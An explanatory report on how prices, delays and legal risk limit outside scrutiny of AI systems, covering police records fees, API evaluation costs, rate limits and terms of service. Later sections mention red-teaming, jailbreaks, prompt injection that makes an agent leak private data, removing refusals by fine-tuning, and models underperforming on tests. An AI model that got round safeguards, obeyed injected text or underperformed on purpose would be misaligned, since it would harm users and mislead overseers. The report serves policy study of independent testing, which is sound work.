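# AI transparency that exists on paper but is costly to use: prices, delays and legal risk

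## How can information be available and still be out of reach?

AI transparency means giving people outside a company or public agency the information they need to judge the AI systems it builds or uses. Developers publish some of this information unprompted in reports. Outsiders have to seek out the rest by buying access to a model and testing it, applying to an online platform for data, or asking a government office for its files. These routes are formally open to many people, but using them takes money, time and effort, and sometimes carries legal risk. Such burdens on using formally open information or access are called friction. Friction matters because it limits external scrutiny, in which people who do not work for an AI system's developer or operator examine the system or how it is used.

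Police records in Virginia can be expensive, and the price varies widely between agencies. In June 2025 the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism, a newsroom at the public broadcaster WHRO, asked nearly two dozen law enforcement agencies for the same records from their Flock Safety cameras, which automatically read the license plates of passing cars. The request included audit logs, which would show which agencies had searched the data and why, but not plate numbers or drivers' details. WHRO's *In Virginia, public information has a price* (2026) reports that the police in Bridgewater and Woodstock supplied the data free. Culpeper's police asked for $6,969, for 120 hours of staff time at $58.08 an hour, and the newsroom withdrew that request without paying. The James City County Sheriff's Office charged only $22 an hour but quoted more than $73,000, because it expected the work, mostly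 review and redaction, to take over 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's full-time work.

None of these departments refused, and the bills were lawful because Virginia is one of nine states with no limit on what agencies may charge for staff hours.

### Refusal and friction

An agency that refuses a records request has to give a reason, which someone else can review. The police department in Lexington, Kentucky, turned down a request for the audits of its own Flock system because it doubted that the requester, Nathan McCamish, counted as a resident of the state. McCamish appealed, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *26-ORD-110* (2026) found that the department had broken the open records law, since he had stated how he qualified. A month earlier, the Kentucky Attorney General's *26-ORD-051* (2026) had found in a second Lexington dispute that the department could lawfully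 withhold every photograph of one license plate over ten days, but not one minute of video from a particular location.

A requester who gets a large bill has much less to contest. Virginia agencies may charge the "actual cost" of a search, and each calculates that cost in its own way. Ian Kalish, a lawyer at the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, told WHRO that there is little clear guidance on what fee is reasonable.

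A high enough fee can amount to a refusal, and a few legal systems treat it as one. Massachusetts bars fees meant to deter access, and its Supervisor of Records rules on some charges before an agency may impose them. The Records Project (2026), an unsigned compilation of those rulings, lists two requests about facial recognition at the State Police. The Supervisor approved a charge of $77,461 for one in 2019 and rejected a charge of $95,250 for the other in 2021.

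Five kinds of friction can keep available information out of reach. Price is what the person seeking access pays to whoever controls it, such as a records fee or the bill for running thousands of queries through a model. Delay is the wait between asking and receiving. Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) reported that the backlog of US Freedom of Information Act requests had hit a record and that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. It added that many reporters now use the law only for projects with deadlines as long as a book's.

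Effort is the work that outsiders do themselves, such as learning the rules, filling in the application, writing the test software and negotiating the scope. Legal risk is the chance that the provider closes the tester's account or sues them. The last kind is conditions on use or publication, which limit what people who get access can do with the results or whom they can tell.

People can often trade one barrier for another, and sometimes they avoid a high price by asking for less. When the activist Josh Stanfield asked the Virginia State Police for communications about Dataminr, a surveillance company, the police found over 900,000 potentially relevant emails and estimated the cost at $1 million. Stanfield settled for invoices and purchase orders, which cost $24.80. On paper the request succeeded, but he didn't get the emails that might have explained whom the company was watching.

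### Who controls access, and what outsiders add

Four channels carry most of the external scrutiny that depends on somebody else's cooperation.

| Channel | Who controls it | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| Company model access | The developer, through prices, rate limits (caps on how much an account may send) and terms of service (the contract a user accepts) | Usually black-box access: the model's inputs and outputs, often through an API, a programming interface for automated requests |
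| Invited evaluation | The developer, which picks the evaluator and negotiates the terms | Anything from early use of a model to a desk inside the company |
| European platform data | A regulator, which approves the researcher under the EU Digital Services Act, and the platform, which holds the data | Non-public data from very large platforms and search engines |
| Public records | The government agency that holds the files, subject to appeal | Contracts, logs and correspondence about the government's own AI |

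In three of the four channels, the organization being examined controls many of the prices, delays and legal risks that its examiners face. In the European channel, it shares that control with a regulator.

Outside testing is useful even though developers test their own models and know far more about them. One reason is that a company may keep what it knows to itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, notes that ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future warming quite accurately while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. Another reason is that a company does not know everything, and a rule that makes it publish what it knows won't reveal the rest. The report says third-party testing helps here because thousands of willing people outnumber any internal or contracted team, people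 from other places and disciplines notice different failures, and outside testers are independent of the developer's money and contracts.

Some of these advantages are more durable than others. A company can expand its own testing by hiring more testers or automating the tests, and it can recruit more widely, but paying testers compromises their independence. There would therefore still be a case for outside testing even if internal testing became very good, though it would depend more on trust in the findings than on the number of flaws found.

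Friction can weaken each of these strengths. Price and effort reduce the number of volunteers. Legal risk favors people backed by an institution's lawyers, which makes the group less varied. Conditions on publication directly affect evaluators' independence, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether a developer pays its outside evaluators and restricts what they may disclose.

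### Older ideas about friction

Most of the theory comes from research on welfare offices and courts. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the experience of dealing with the state into learning costs (finding out what the rules are and whether they apply to you), compliance costs (the forms, documents and fees) and psychological costs such as stress. Donald Moynihan told Kalena Thomhave in an interview that "red tape" is about the rules themselves, while burden is about how people experience them. The same rule can therefore be much more burdensome for a graduate student filing for the first time than for a national newspaper with a records lawyer.

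*Administrative Burden* also claims that the amount of burden, and how it is split between the citizen and the state, is often a deliberate political choice. ResponsiveGov's *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2025) offers some evidence that officials can choose otherwise. It credits the US Department of Homeland Security with cutting the paperwork and similar effort it requires of the public by 21 million hours.

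The economist Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudges" with Cass Sunstein, used the harsher word "sludge" in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) for practices that make wise decisions and socially useful activity harder. In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler defined it by two features, "Friction and bad intentions." Bad intentions are hard to establish from outside. A sheriff's office that quotes 3,300 hours may want to deter the reporter, or it may have multiplied many log entries by a cautious guess at the time each one needs. The requester's bill is the same either way, which is a good reason to study friction without first settling motives.

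Some friction also has defenders. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) asked how a government could steer benefits to those who need them most when it cannot observe need directly. Part of their answer was the "ordeal", a pure waste of the applicant's time or comfort. Suppose one eligible person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If the ordeal reduces each applicant's well-being by 11 units, the first person still gains 89 and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't apply. Eyal and Herlitz give waiting times, travel and form-filling as typical ordeals in health care. A fee is slightly different because the agency receives the money, whereas nobody gains from the wait.

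As Nichols and Zeckhauser explain, the sorting works only if the restriction burdens the people it is meant to deter substantially more than the people it is meant to serve. Whether friction does this for requests for AI information is an empirical question, and the model gives no reason to assume that it does.

The other defense is privacy. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee wanted the FBI's "rap sheet", or criminal history, on Charles Medico, whose family company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. Entries on a rap sheet may already be public in local court files or police records, but all nine justices agreed that the FBI could withhold the compiled version. They saw a privacy interest in the information's "practical obscurity" because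 the scattered originals were so hard to assemble that collecting them changed what strangers could learn about a person. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) told federal agencies to apply the idea well beyond rap sheets.

The ruling protects private citizens, though, and the Court contrasted their records with information that shows how an agency does its job. The ruling offers little support for keeping an agency's own conduct obscure. Plate-reader systems hold both kinds of information. Audit logs record what officers searched for, while ten days of photographs of one plate can show where a driver went. Separating the two is expensive. Most of the James City County estimate was for removing personal details to protect drivers' privacy.

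### When does an investigator give up?

A simple inequality puts all these costs on one scale. An investigator who weighs expected gains against expected costs goes ahead if

p × d × V > money + labor + q × L

Here p is the chance of getting a usable result, and V is what that result is worth to the investigator. The factor d discounts that value for delay, from 1 if waiting doesn't reduce it to 0 if the result arrives too late to matter. The right-hand side adds up the fees, the cost of the investigator's own work, and the legal risk, which is the chance of legal trouble (q) times the loss it would bring (L). Conditions on publication lower the left-hand side, because a finding that nobody may publish is less usable or worth less.

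In an invented example, a reporter plans to test a model. A usable result would be worth $60,000, the chance of getting one is 0.5, and the delay factor is 0.8. Fees come to $5,000 and labor to $6,000. A 5 percent chance of losing $100,000 in a legal dispute adds an expected $5,000.

| Invented case | Expected value | Expected cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $24,000 | $16,000 | Goes ahead |
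| Longer delay (d = 0.6) | $18,000 | $16,000 | Goes ahead |
| Doubled labor ($12,000) | $24,000 | $22,000 | Goes ahead |
| Both together | $18,000 | $22,000 | Abandoned |
| Both, but no legal risk | $18,000 | $17,000 | Goes ahead |

The project can go ahead with either setback alone, but not with both. A company or agency could therefore truthfully say that no single obstacle stops anyone. In the last row, removing the legal risk makes the project feasible again, even though the delay and the extra work remain.

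Real decisions don't follow this rule exactly. It treats a 5 percent chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain bill for $5,000, but a freelancer whom the loss would bankrupt probably wouldn't. This is one source of the chilling effect, in which people leave lawful and useful work undone because they fear the consequences. Available cash also matters. WHRO's newsroom may have judged the Culpeper logs to be worth less than $6,969, or it may have had better uses for the money that month, and the withdrawal is consistent with both. Investigators also don't know the numbers when they start, and the Virginia reporters learned the price only by asking.

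The more serious problem is that V includes only what the investigator gains, such as a story, a publication or a reputation. If the logs revealed improper searches, everyone who drives past the cameras would benefit, and the newsroom could not charge them for it. Under federal records law, a requester's identity has no bearing on what an agency must release, so U.S. Department of Justice guidance adopts the axiom that "disclosure to one is disclosure to all." Whoever pays for the first search is therefore partly paying for everyone else's.

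Suppose the abandoned project in the table would have been worth $500,000 to the public (again an invented figure). With the same odds and delay, its expected public value is $150,000, against costs of $22,000. The project is still abandoned, because the person who decides bears the whole cost and receives a small share of the benefit. When many investigators face the same choice, society gets less external scrutiny than it would be willing to pay for.

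This doesn't mean that every request should be answered for free. Someone has to pay for Culpeper's 120 hours, and waiving the fee would shift that cost to the town's taxpayers. But taxpayers are also among the people who could benefit from knowing how the police use the cameras.

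## What does it cost to test an AI model through its public interface?

Friction is easiest to price when an outsider buys access to a company's model, because developers publish what they charge and how much each customer may use. The fee for an evaluation, a structured test of how a model behaves, comes from one multiplication:

model fee = models × questions × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

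A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than an English word. Input is the text the tester sends, and output is the text the model returns, including any reasoning before its answer. Testers also have to score the answers and pay the people who build the test.

At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their top general-release models. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives these prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives them for Fable. OpenAI charges half as much for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later.

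### How many trials, and how long is each?

To show with 95 percent confidence that a model reveals a customer's password in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n conversations would be 0.999 to the power n, which falls below 5 percent at n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

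The calculation assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Testers often ask each question several times, since a model can answer the same question differently, but a repeat usually provides less information than a new question. With m repeats per question and a correlation of ρ between them, N trials count as roughly N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If a tester asked 300 questions ten times each and the correlation was 0.3, the 3,000 trials would count as about 810, and the tester could rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 270.

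Testing a model with short questions is cheap. A trial with 500 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens costs 6.4 cents at the prices above, so 3,000 trials cost $192, or $96 as a batch job.

Agents are much more expensive to test. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and at every step the whole history of the task goes back in as input. In an invented example, a 50-step task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 4,000 tokens, of which the model writes 1,000. By the end, the tester has sent 5.4 million input tokens, although only 206,000 of them were new, and at full price the attempt costs $45. OpenAI discounts repeated input, charging $10 per million tokens to store text for half an hour and 40 cents per million to reuse it. With this discount, one attempt costs about $6.14 and 3,000 attempts cost $18,400. The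 batch discount helps little because each step has to wait for the previous step's result.

Real tasks can cost more than this invented one. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase, a benchmark (a fixed set of tests) of long office-style tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports $17.79 per task for Opus 5 and $22.30 for the older Fable 5. Three thousand attempts at those prices would cost between $53,000 and $67,000.

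| Cost | 3,000 short questions | 3,000 agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $192 | $18,400 |
| Web searches and rented computers | $0 | $1,300 |
| Scoring by a cheaper model | $18 | $1,300 |
| Staff time at $75 an hour | $6,000 (80 hours) | $15,000 (200 hours) |
| Total | $6,210 | $36,000 |

The staff hours are guesses, and the other rows apply OpenAI's price list to assumed amounts of use. By these estimates, model fees make up half the bill for the agent tasks but only 3 percent for short questions, so a company could give its tokens away and barely change who can afford the short-question test.

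Scoring costs little in the table only because another model does it. A person would need 100 hours to score the short answers at two minutes each, and 1,500 hours, or $112,500, to score the agents' records at half an hour each. Artificial Analysis therefore also uses models as judges, including a rotating panel of them for one of its agent benchmarks (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Model judges work badly for rare failures unless a person checks their verdicts. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers will raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 trials, and a person has to read each one. If the judge also misses a fifth of real failures, the tester needs 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000.

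Testers must pay most of these costs again for each new model. Anthropic released three Fable models between June and November 2026, and running the agent test on all three would cost about $63,000, excluding staff time.

### Which limits slow a tester down?

Rate limits on commercial access now look high enough for tests that use short questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that such limits may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. But according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers on its standard entry tier can use 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute on Fable 5.2. At those limits, the 3,000 short questions would take about 45 minutes.

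The agent test would take about 25 hours on the same tier if the tester's software stores and reuses text properly, because Anthropic doesn't count reused text toward the limit. If the software re-sent everything as new, the test would take more than 22 days.

The entry tier allows a million tokens a minute, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. OpenAI estimates a request's size from its character count, so text that an agent re-sends appears to count in full toward the limit. If so, the agent test would take 11 days on the entry tier, just under three days on the next, and about seven hours on the highest.

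An organization reaches OpenAI's highest tier once it has bought $500 of credit in total, and it may then spend up to $200,000 a month. Anyone who can afford the agent test can therefore avoid the slower tiers.

On Anthropic's tiers, the monthly spending cap matters far more than the limits per minute. The cap is $500 on the entry tier, $1,000 on the second and $200,000 on the third. Reused text is cheaper with Fable than with Astra, so the agent test might cost $15,000 in model fees. A tester who stayed on the entry tier would need 30 months to spend that much.

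Few testers would wait that long, because Anthropic moves organizations to higher tiers as they build up a history of use. But it says "There's no deposit or purchase that moves you up." Customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, and organizations that link a Team subscription to claim its monthly API credits go to at least the second tier. A new customer with $15,000 to spend still needs Anthropic's agreement to spend it quickly. New accounts may also start on a lower tier called "Evaluation," for which Anthropic publishes no figures.

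Both companies have ordinary reasons for these limits. Anthropic cites fraud and abuse, and OpenAI adds that one heavy user could slow the service for everybody else. A good evaluation also looks like an attack, because both send a sudden burst of thousands of strange requests from a new account.

OpenAI has loosened its limits quickly. An earlier version of its *GPT-6 Astra* page listed 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute for the lowest paid tier. The page now lists 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute for that tier.

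### What have real evaluations cost?

The best-documented academic bill comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project to test AI agents in a standard way. It ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. The project's software spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the running time from weeks to hours.

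The project required more than that bill covers. The paper has 31 authors, and $40,000 would not have covered many of their salaries for long. A university group without such a team would have to build the same software itself or learn to use the paper's version.

The leaderboard has since grown. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counted 242 agent runs on it, which cost about $46,000 in total, and found that testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in API fees. Many university departments can afford that, but a freelance journalist who wants to compare ten agents may not be able to.

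Such figures are less precise than they look. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 58,197 records from the same leaderboard and found that inconsistent cost accounting could distort comparisons between agents, so it recalculated the costs using one standard method.

Artificial Analysis runs a larger commercial program. Its Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score. When version 4.0 of the index came out, The Decoder, a technology news site, published the cost of a full run for several models. The site reported two more such costs in June 2026.

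| Model | Cost of one full index run |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | $988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1,510 |
| GPT-5.2 | $2,322 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $4,970 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $9,940 |

A single benchmark can make up a good part of the total cost. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, cost about $2,200 to run on Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Testers can shrink these bills by running only some of the tasks. Researchers have found subsets that rank agents in nearly the same order as the full benchmark does. This helps someone comparing agents, but someone looking for a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts still needs all the trials.

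### Do cheaper tokens outweigh longer tasks?

Prices per token are falling. Anthropic cut Fable's prices from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40 with version 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra by the same amounts. The drop is much larger for a fixed level of ability. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on Artificial Analysis' data, puts the drop at 10 to 100 times within six to eighteen months.

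The newest models use more tokens, however. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that the model used about 40 percent more output tokens per task than its predecessor and took about three times as many steps on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that a lower price for reused text saved about $1.40 per index task with Fable 5.1, but the model wrote around 1.7 times as much as Fable 5. At the highest setting for effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem, the cost per task still rose from $3.14 to $3.76.

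Testers also keep moving to harder tests, because new models soon master the old ones. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task on the Artificial Analysis index at its second-highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis then moved to version 5.0 of the index, which relies heavily on agent tasks. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* put the cost at $10.85 per task for what appears to be the same setting. That was about four times as much, although neither the model nor its list price had changed.

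A stronger model, or one with a higher token price, can cost less per task. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase for 20 percent less per task. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models despite its higher token price, because it needed fewer tokens in several evaluations.

The cost therefore depends on what the tester wants to know. Repeating last year's test on a model of last year's ability keeps getting cheaper. But external scrutiny mostly concerns the newest models and the work people now give them, where longer tasks have so far raised costs more than price cuts have lowered them. In the clearest example, the cost of a full index run rose from $1,510 for Opus 4.5 to $4,970 for Opus 4.8, apparently at the same token price, though different effort settings may explain some of the increase.

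A tester can save money by choosing a lower effort setting. The lowest setting on Fable 5.1 cost $4.47 per task instead of $10.85, but it scored 38 on the index instead of 50. A cheap test may therefore miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would pay to bring out.

### Obstacles that money does not remove

Companies put filters on their strongest models to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the filters also block questions from testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected independent tests of Fable 5. The API refused flagged questions, and evaluators could either count a refusal as a failure or have the weaker Opus 4.8 answer instead. They chose differently, so their scores are not fully comparable. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 before its launch,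 found that Opus 4.8 answered in its place on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index and 9 percent of those in Humanity's Last Exam.

If a filter sends 9 percent of 3,000 trials to another model, the statistical loss is small, because the remaining 2,730 still rule out failure rates above about 1 in 910 if none of them fails. The bigger problem is that the missing trials are concentrated in the subjects where a failure would be most harmful. A test of how the product works for the public should count the filter as part of the product, but the redirected trials reveal little about what the original model could do if the filter failed.

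Anthropic reports that it has since made the biology filters much less prone to false alarms. It still sends many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, but security teams and life scientists can apply to verification programs for looser filters. OpenAI likewise offers its cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, and its life sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind, only to customers in "trusted access" programs. GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much per token as GPT-6 Astra.

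Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to approved applicants. Anthropic publishes its score of 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering known security flaws, but outsiders can't check that score without approval. The restrictions have a real justification, since a model that finds security flaws for a tester will also find them for a criminal. But they also mean that ordinary paid access is most limited where the public has most reason to want independent testing.

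The cost of testing also depends on where the tester lives. OpenAI serves only certain countries, and it charges a laboratory in Nairobi the same dollar price as one in San Francisco. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that speakers of less common languages pay more for the same useful output, and that exchange-rate swings make their bills harder to predict. Testing a model in Kiswahili can therefore cost more than testing it in English, and a budget set in shillings may run out before the year ends.

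Paying customers also see less than they would need for the most efficient tests. Before it picks each token, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate, and testers who can see the logarithms of these numbers (log-probabilities) can sometimes skip most of the sampling. If the failure is a single word, such as "yes" to a request that calls for "no", one query could show that its probability is 0.001. Without log-probabilities, the tester needs thousands of trials to estimate that number. Charnock and colleagues classify access to log-probabilities as "grey-box", a step beyond the usual black-box access. OpenAI does not list them among the features of GPT-6 Astra. Log-probabilities are also less useful for testing models that reason at length before answering, since the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning before it.

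According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who can read a model's reasoning are better able to tell whether it can't do a task or is refusing or underperforming. A tester who sees only the final answer may record all three as the same failure.

OpenAI has also stopped offering new users fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own examples. Evaluators use fine-tuning to stop a model from refusing requests, so that they can test what it is able to do.

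### What happens when the model is gone?

Outsiders can repeat a test only while the company keeps the model running, and a result that nobody can repeat is weaker evidence. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication needs stable access to the same version even after newer ones come out. Companies don't promise this access for long. On December 1, 2026, about a year after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed it as deprecated, which means that it plans to withdraw the model. Sonnet 4.5 had the same label in a late November version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* and was no longer listed a week later.

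A year is a short time in academic research. If a group spends four months on a test and eight in peer review, the model could become unavailable just as the findings are published, and a skeptical reader would be unable to repeat the test.

Replication can be difficult even before then. OpenAI offers "snapshots" so that customers can stay on one fixed version, but GPT-6 Astra has only one snapshot, and its name doesn't include a date. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to many models, users also can't set GPT-6 Astra's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Testers often turn the temperature down to make repeated runs more alike.

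Published logs are a partial substitute for running new tests. Kapoor and colleagues released all the logs from their agent tests, 2.5 billion tokens in total. Others can use them to check the scoring or look for behavior the team missed, but not to see how the model would respond to new prompts.

Keeping old models available costs the company money because it has to reserve computers for software that few customers still want. Testing a model that has left the market is also less urgent, unless its successors share its faults.

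### How much do free credits help?

AI companies give some researchers free API credits. Adan and colleagues cite Anthropic's credits for safety research as an example. Credits are a natural remedy for high fees, and they cost the company less than their face value because it pays for the computing, not the list price.

Research credits help most with mid-priced studies, such as one that costs a few hundred dollars to run and that a student can write in their spare time. If a program gave each researcher $1,000 in credits, that would cover the model fees for the short-question test five times over. But those fees were only $192 of the test's $6,210 cost, and credits can't pay for staff. For the agent test, $1,000 buys about 160 attempts. If none of them failed, the tester could rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 54, which is much higher than 1 in 1,000.

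The delay in getting a decision can outweigh the value of the credits. Less than three months passed between one Fable release and the next in 2026, so a program that took three months to decide would often deliver credits for a model that already had a successor.

For any such arrangement, Adan and colleagues ask who may apply and from which countries, how long access lasts, whether the researcher can renew it, and what the provider requires about use and publication. A program restricted to safety research at universities, for example, would exclude a reporter who wanted to test a hiring tool.

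The company's power to withdraw its support is harder to fix with a bigger budget. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but give credits only partial marks because the provider can take them back. Even without a threat, a researcher who hopes to renew their credits next year has a reason to choose a less embarrassing subject or phrase a finding more gently. Paying customers also depend on the company, because it can close their accounts, but they don't need to ask it for money.

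Adan and colleagues looked for the effects of such dependence in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Projects that designed their own tests but didn't control their computing, funding or model access never reached more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the study's idea of independence, which already includes being able to continue without the provider's approval. The sample is also small, and the study relied on the projects' published documents.

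In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in a joint international test of AI agents. Its researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself. Free credits might have let the Kenyan team run them, but only for as long as the company supplying the credits agreed.

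## What legal risk do outside testers run?

An AI company can close a paying tester's account if a test breaks its terms of service. In principle it can also sue for breach of contract or invoke laws against hacking. Several researchers have lost accounts, but no major AI developer is known to have sued someone for testing its models in good faith.

### How can a test break a contract?

Terms of service usually list forbidden uses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, incorporate the company's usage policy, so a customer who breaks the policy also breaks the contract.

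These lists cause trouble for testers because they forbid asking a model for harmful content as well as the harm that might follow. To find out whether a model will write a scam email, a tester has to ask for one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans generating content for scams, and that clause has no exception for a tester who deletes the result.

Other clauses restrict testers' methods. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, and with a 2025 copy of OpenAI's contract for API customers.

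| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a model's safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden without Anthropic's prior authorization |
| Collecting answers automatically | Forbidden for individuals; API customers may extract data only in the ways the service permits | The usage policy bans automated sign-ups and "spammy behavior" |
| Training other models on the answers | Forbidden if those models compete with OpenAI's, though the API contract has an exception | Forbidden for any AI model without prior authorization |
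| Penalties short of a lawsuit | Suspension or termination, with an appeal to customer support | Warning, limits on use, suspension or termination |

These clauses can hinder ordinary evaluations. OpenAI bans automated collection, so a tester studying ChatGPT itself has to type in the questions by hand. The API allows automation, but the model may behave differently there without ChatGPT's instructions and features. Under Anthropic's training clause, a team would need permission to use Claude's answers to train a small model that scores later tests cheaply, even though nobody would buy that model instead of Claude.

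The other large developers have similar rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five banned abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails or getting around a ban. The researchers concluded that these terms would prohibit independent research on how easily users can breach guardrails.

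Anthropic's terms were the most extensive, while Google's were brief and spread over several documents, which made it hard to tell which ones applied. Neither approach helps testers much, since detailed terms may rule out their test and vague ones leave them unsure what is allowed. OpenAI's terms required its approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. xAI's terms named Texas as the place for resolving disputes and DeepSeek's named Hangzhou, so a tester in Nairobi might have to find a lawyer in either.

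Closing an account is much easier for a company than suing, because it takes no judge and very little money. OpenAI reserves the right to do it if someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI," which, read literally, could include bad publicity. To win damages for breach of contract, a company normally has to show that the breach caused it a loss. A paying tester has already paid for the computing, so the company would have to show some other loss, such as the cost of an investigation or the customers it lost when the results came out.

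### What protection did developers offer in 2024?

The most detailed review of testers' protection, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), is now more than two years old and covers the policies of seven developers. Red teaming means probing a system for failures, as an adversary might, to report them. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, account closure or both, under stated conditions.

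| Developer | Legal protection for testers in early 2024 | Did it give reasons when it enforced its rules? | Could users appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at the company's discretion | No | No |
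| Cohere | No safe harbor, but its policy allowed stress tests if testers reported violations | No | No |
| Google | None | In general terms | No |
| Inflection | None | In general terms | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Most of this protection covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account, but not tests that got a chatbot to produce hate speech or dangerous advice. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith, so they could decide after the fact that their promise didn't apply. OpenAI extended its protection to model safety research after seeing a draft of the paper, although the new wording left some doubt about which activities it protected.

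The researchers knew of account suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, so it is impossible to judge how common the suspensions were or how many the companies could have justified. They did describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper. Southen found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem," and Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a tester hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and Midjourney's bans extended to credit cards and email addresses. In its terms, the company also warned users who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

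Special access programs were a poor substitute for open testing. OpenAI had a program for researchers, and Anthropic gave some researchers early access to its models. But companies often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, so a researcher couldn't tell a slow approval from a refusal. Many researchers also had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred, and it may overrepresent people with a grievance.

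Legal risk also seems to have influenced which models researchers chose. Meta let people download Llama 2 and run it on their own machines, so no company could suspend them for a forbidden prompt. Longpre and colleagues found that most independent red teaming focused on Meta's and OpenAI's models. They gave the fear of suspension as one reason for Llama's popularity, while OpenAI's models attracted testers because they were powerful, widely used and available through an API. Llama 2 still came with a license, which ended if someone used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

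### What has changed since then?

Companies now offer more ways to report flaws, but their contracts still forbid much of the testing that would find those flaws. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024) that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief based on the same review of seven companies, again concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

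OpenAI (2026) went further in March and began paying the public for reports of some safety flaws, such as text on a website that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. OpenAI accepts a report of this kind of attack only if it works at least half the time, which excludes the one-in-a-thousand failures that an expensive statistical test might find. The program also excludes "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI's policy for publicly cataloging security flaws also leaves out jailbreaks, although the company encourages people to report safety problems through other channels.

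Testing outside the program's scope isn't automatically a breach, but the tester gets no reward and must still follow the ordinary terms, which ban bypassing safeguards.

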